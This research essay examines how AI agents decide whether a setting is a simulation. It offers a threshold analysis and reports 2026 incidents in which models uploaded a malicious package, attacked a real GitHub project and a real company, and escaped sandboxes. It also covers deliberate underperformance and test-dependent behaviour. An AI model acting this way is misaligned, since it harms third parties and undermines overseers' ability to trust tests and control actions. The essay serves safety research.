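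Now suppose the operator can check the connection. The check reports a seal in 99% of simulated settings and, by mistake, in 0.5% of real ones. A report of a seal is therefore 198 times as likely in a simulated setting as in a real one, so the agent may act on it. Over 1,000 cases, 900 of them simulated, the agent would gain 891b from acting in simulated settings and lose 500b on average from acting in real ones. The check is worth about 0.39b each time, and the agent should ask for it if the delay would lose less than that.

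If the check missed 1% of real settings instead of 0.5%, its report would favour a simulation by only 99 to 1. The agent should then refuse whatever the check showed, so the check would not help with this decision. It might still be worth running, because an operator would want to know about a leak for other reasons.

### Three policies

An agent could act on its current estimate of whether the setting is real, behave the same whatever that estimate is, or stop and ask. The table compares these policies over 10,000 runs that each offer an action with L = 1,000b. The setting is real in 100 of the runs.

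I assume the following error rates, all of which I made up. An agent judging for itself acts in 95% of simulated settings and wrongly acts in 20% of real ones. Each question to the operator causes a delay, which I count as a loss of 0.1b. An operator who checks the connection approves 99% of requests in simulated settings and 0.5% in real ones. An operator who assumes the setting is sealed without checking approves 99% in both.

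| Policy | Acts in simulated settings | Acts in real settings | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on its own estimate | 9,405 | 20 | −10,595b |
| Treat every setting as real | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an operator who checks | 9,801 | 0.5 | +8,301b |
| Ask an operator who assumes a seal | 9,801 | 99 | −90,199b |

An agent that acts on its own estimate can proceed without asking anyone. If its probabilities were accurate and it respected the threshold, it would on average do at least as well as an agent that always refused. But in the example, it beats refusing only if it acts in fewer than 10 of the 100 real settings. This policy also gives the agent an incentive to conclude that nothing is real, because it can then finish the task.

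Behaving the same in every setting removes that reason. An agent that would not publish the package either way gains nothing by deciding that the registry is a mock-up. This policy also makes tests more useful, because the operator can expect the agent to act in live use as it did in the test.

The drawback is that the agent will refuse harmless actions that the operator wanted. Anthropic thinks uploading the malicious package may have been the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise. If so, an agent that treated the registry as real would have failed the exercise, and the operator might have underestimated its ability to carry out such an attack. This is a serious problem in tests meant to measure how dangerous a model is.

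The operator can avoid much of this downside by naming the systems that the agent may attack. The agent can then attack those systems, and no others, in every setting. But each name has to refer to the same machine even if the test leaks. Permission to attack "the package registry" covers a mock-up in a sealed test, but could seem to cover the public registry if the test leaks. Specifying an internal machine by its verified identity would avoid this ambiguity.

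Measurements can also go wrong when an agent does behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes prompts, refined over several rounds, that led four older models to underperform deliberately. Accuracy on arithmetic fell to 20% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and to zero for Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts were chosen because they produced this effect, so the results show that it is possible, not that it is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) mentions a case from ordinary testing in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

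In the table, stopping to ask has the best outcome if the operator investigates and the worst if the operator does not. The operators of the leaking tests in 2026 believed the tests were sealed, so they might well have approved unless the agent's question gave them a reason to check the connection.

Asking also requires someone to answer, and no person sent messages during the 2026 incidents. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a misconfiguration stopped its abort command from working. Agents that ask too often also annoy people, and the rewards used to train Mythos 5 discouraged unnecessary questions.

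Software can force a stop without relying on the agent's judgement. Anthropic tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on three of the recorded incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. After three denials in a row, it asks the user what to do. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. The classifier would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because it was instructed not to block intended hacking exercises. A safeguard that makes exceptions for exercises can make the same mistake as the agent about what is an exercise.

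### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, generally favours good judgement over fixed rules. It makes exceptions where errors are very costly, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three seem to apply to attacks that would be acceptable only in a simulation. The harm could be severe, the models in the 2026 incidents judged their surroundings badly, and anyone who wanted a real attack could describe the target as an exercise.

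Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning, partly because current models can do harm through mistaken beliefs or a limited understanding of their context. A model that feels sure it is in a simulation should therefore still obey an instruction to stop. But Anthropic also does not want Claude to be helpful only in a "refuse-if-in-doubt way". The threshold can satisfy both demands, because doubt about the setting blocks an action only when the action would do serious harm if the setting were real.

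The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec recommends reducing the impact of a model's errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents have to fill in missing details of their instructions while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Opus 4.7 filled in such a detail when it assumed that a real company was in scope. An agent that prioritized controlling side effects would have assumed the company was out of scope, and would have lost only some progress if it was wrong.

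### What changed the models' conduct

In Anthropic's resampling experiments, the Claude models were far from following the threshold. Clearer signs of a real system made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that its target might be real. But when replayed from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, it took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, whether Anthropic added signs of a real system, added signs of a simulation, or changed nothing. When replayed from an earlier point, it did so between 74% and 89% of the time across the three conditions. In one replay, Mythos 5 considered whether it had found the real package index or a very complete simulation, then wrote "proceeding regardless".

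Anthropic then added a line to a tool's output saying that the server was live, on the public internet and not an imitation. After reading this, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So its conduct depended on whether the target was real, but it changed course only when the evidence was almost conclusive. With L = 1,000b, it should have stopped unless it was 99.9% sure it was in a simulation.

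Even a plain statement may not stop an agent. In the separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Kumari reports that the UK institute repeatedly gave the model information that its targets were real people unrelated to the test, but the model continued. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The targets and the wording differed from those in the package experiment, so it is hard to tell why a statement worked only in that experiment.

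Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had originally recognised a real company, and inserted the beginning of its next thought. The model responded strongly to the conclusion placed in its reasoning.

| Inserted thought | Replays in which it backed off within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Neutral | 14% |
| The situation is simulated | 0% |
| The situation is real | 100% |

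Editing the model's thought is an unusually powerful intervention, because the model has no reason to distrust what appears to be its own conclusion. The result shows that the model would stop once it concluded the situation was real, but not that better evidence would have led it to that conclusion.

Opus 4.7 already believed its target was a real company, so more evidence of this should not have changed its conduct. Anthropic tested this by adding a registration record for a business several years old, and separately tested two signs that the attack was not authorised.

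| Added to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Business registration record | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The notice almost eliminated the more intrusive actions, and the operator's note stopped everything. Opus 4.7 evidently took permission into account when something prompted it to. When Anthropic replayed key moments without such a prompt, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of cases. Developers could probably prevent this failure more effectively by making the model check its permission than by making it better at recognising real companies.

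Offering the research model a penalty-free exit also helped. With that option, it always gave up soon after finding its target dead. When replays began later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. The option therefore seems to work best before the model has invested effort in an alternative. It does little harm in tests that work properly, though an agent that learns that quitting carries no penalty might give up on tasks that are merely hard. Anthropic's instructions addressed this by requiring a valid justification for quitting.

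### When the model is right that nothing is real

To compare more models, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated scope. An automated auditor simulated the environment and tried to elicit bad behaviour. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These actions included faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system.

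The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than some older ones. The rate was 21% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate set of simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its sandbox, while Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs. Mythos 5.1 did not hold back as consistently in an exercise that asked it to hack something.

These rates are hard to interpret because the models were right that the exercise was simulated. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation. If the auditor's messages revealed the simulation, for instance because they read like a language model's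 writing, a model could have been justifiably certain that nobody would get hurt.

The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that had overwhelming evidence from one that guessed correctly. Researchers could separate the two by making the simulation more convincing and checking whether harmful actions become rarer. A model that used the threshold would stop taking harmful actions well before the simulation could fool it, because a small doubt that the environment was fake would be enough. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to take severe actions even when they had concluded that the environment was fake, so the confound can't fully explain their improvement.

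### Whether stated awareness changes behaviour

If models behave differently when they believe they are being tested, it matters whether that belief affects their behaviour through the reasoning they write. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared answers in which reasoning models mentioned a test with answers in which they did not, and also inserted such remarks into the reasoning. Heidari and colleagues report that this work found the remarks had little causal effect on open-weight models' behaviour on benchmarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the same work as finding at most small effects.

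Heidari and colleagues cite two other studies that did find effects. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that stating that it was aware of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety benchmark. In experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025), reasoning about being in a test reduced how often models took covert actions. These results don't necessarily contradict Knecht's, because they come from different models and kinds of behaviour. A remark about a test might hardly affect a model's answer to a benchmark question but still make it less likely to hide something.

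Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, offer a partial explanation. They looked for neurons, the individual units of a network, whose activity differed when a model wrote that it might be in a test. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity on other passages. In the main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers mentioned a test before this change, and at most 1.4% did afterward.

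In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even among answers that had not mentioned a test. The loss of remarks about tests explained only 4–10% of the fall. When Feng and colleagues preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal, they recovered about half of the lost refusals, while mentions of tests stayed rare. The same neurons seem to contribute to both remarks about tests and refusals. Experiments that change a model's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being observed may therefore work partly by directly changing its tendency to refuse.

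A model's behaviour can also depend on what it thinks a test is for. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers would review its response made it about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same prompt made Qwen3-235B refuse 22 points more often. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts behind this comparison. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes a similar split that Google DeepMind found within one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway, especially if it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation. If it suspected a trap, it tended to avoid the bait.

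Telling a model that a situation is real can have a similar effect to telling it that someone will grade its answer. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests, framed in different ways. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% of those described as real and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B, but most of the framings had no significant effect on most models. In a separate experiment with a small DeepSeek model, a hypothetical framing cut outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance stayed at about 11% because the model gave more ambiguous answers.

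These were mostly chat requests, so they are weak evidence about an agent that has spent hours on a task. They do make it risky for an operator to estimate live behaviour by discarding the test runs in which a model mentions a test. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer on benchmarks, even though the models never said they were being evaluated.
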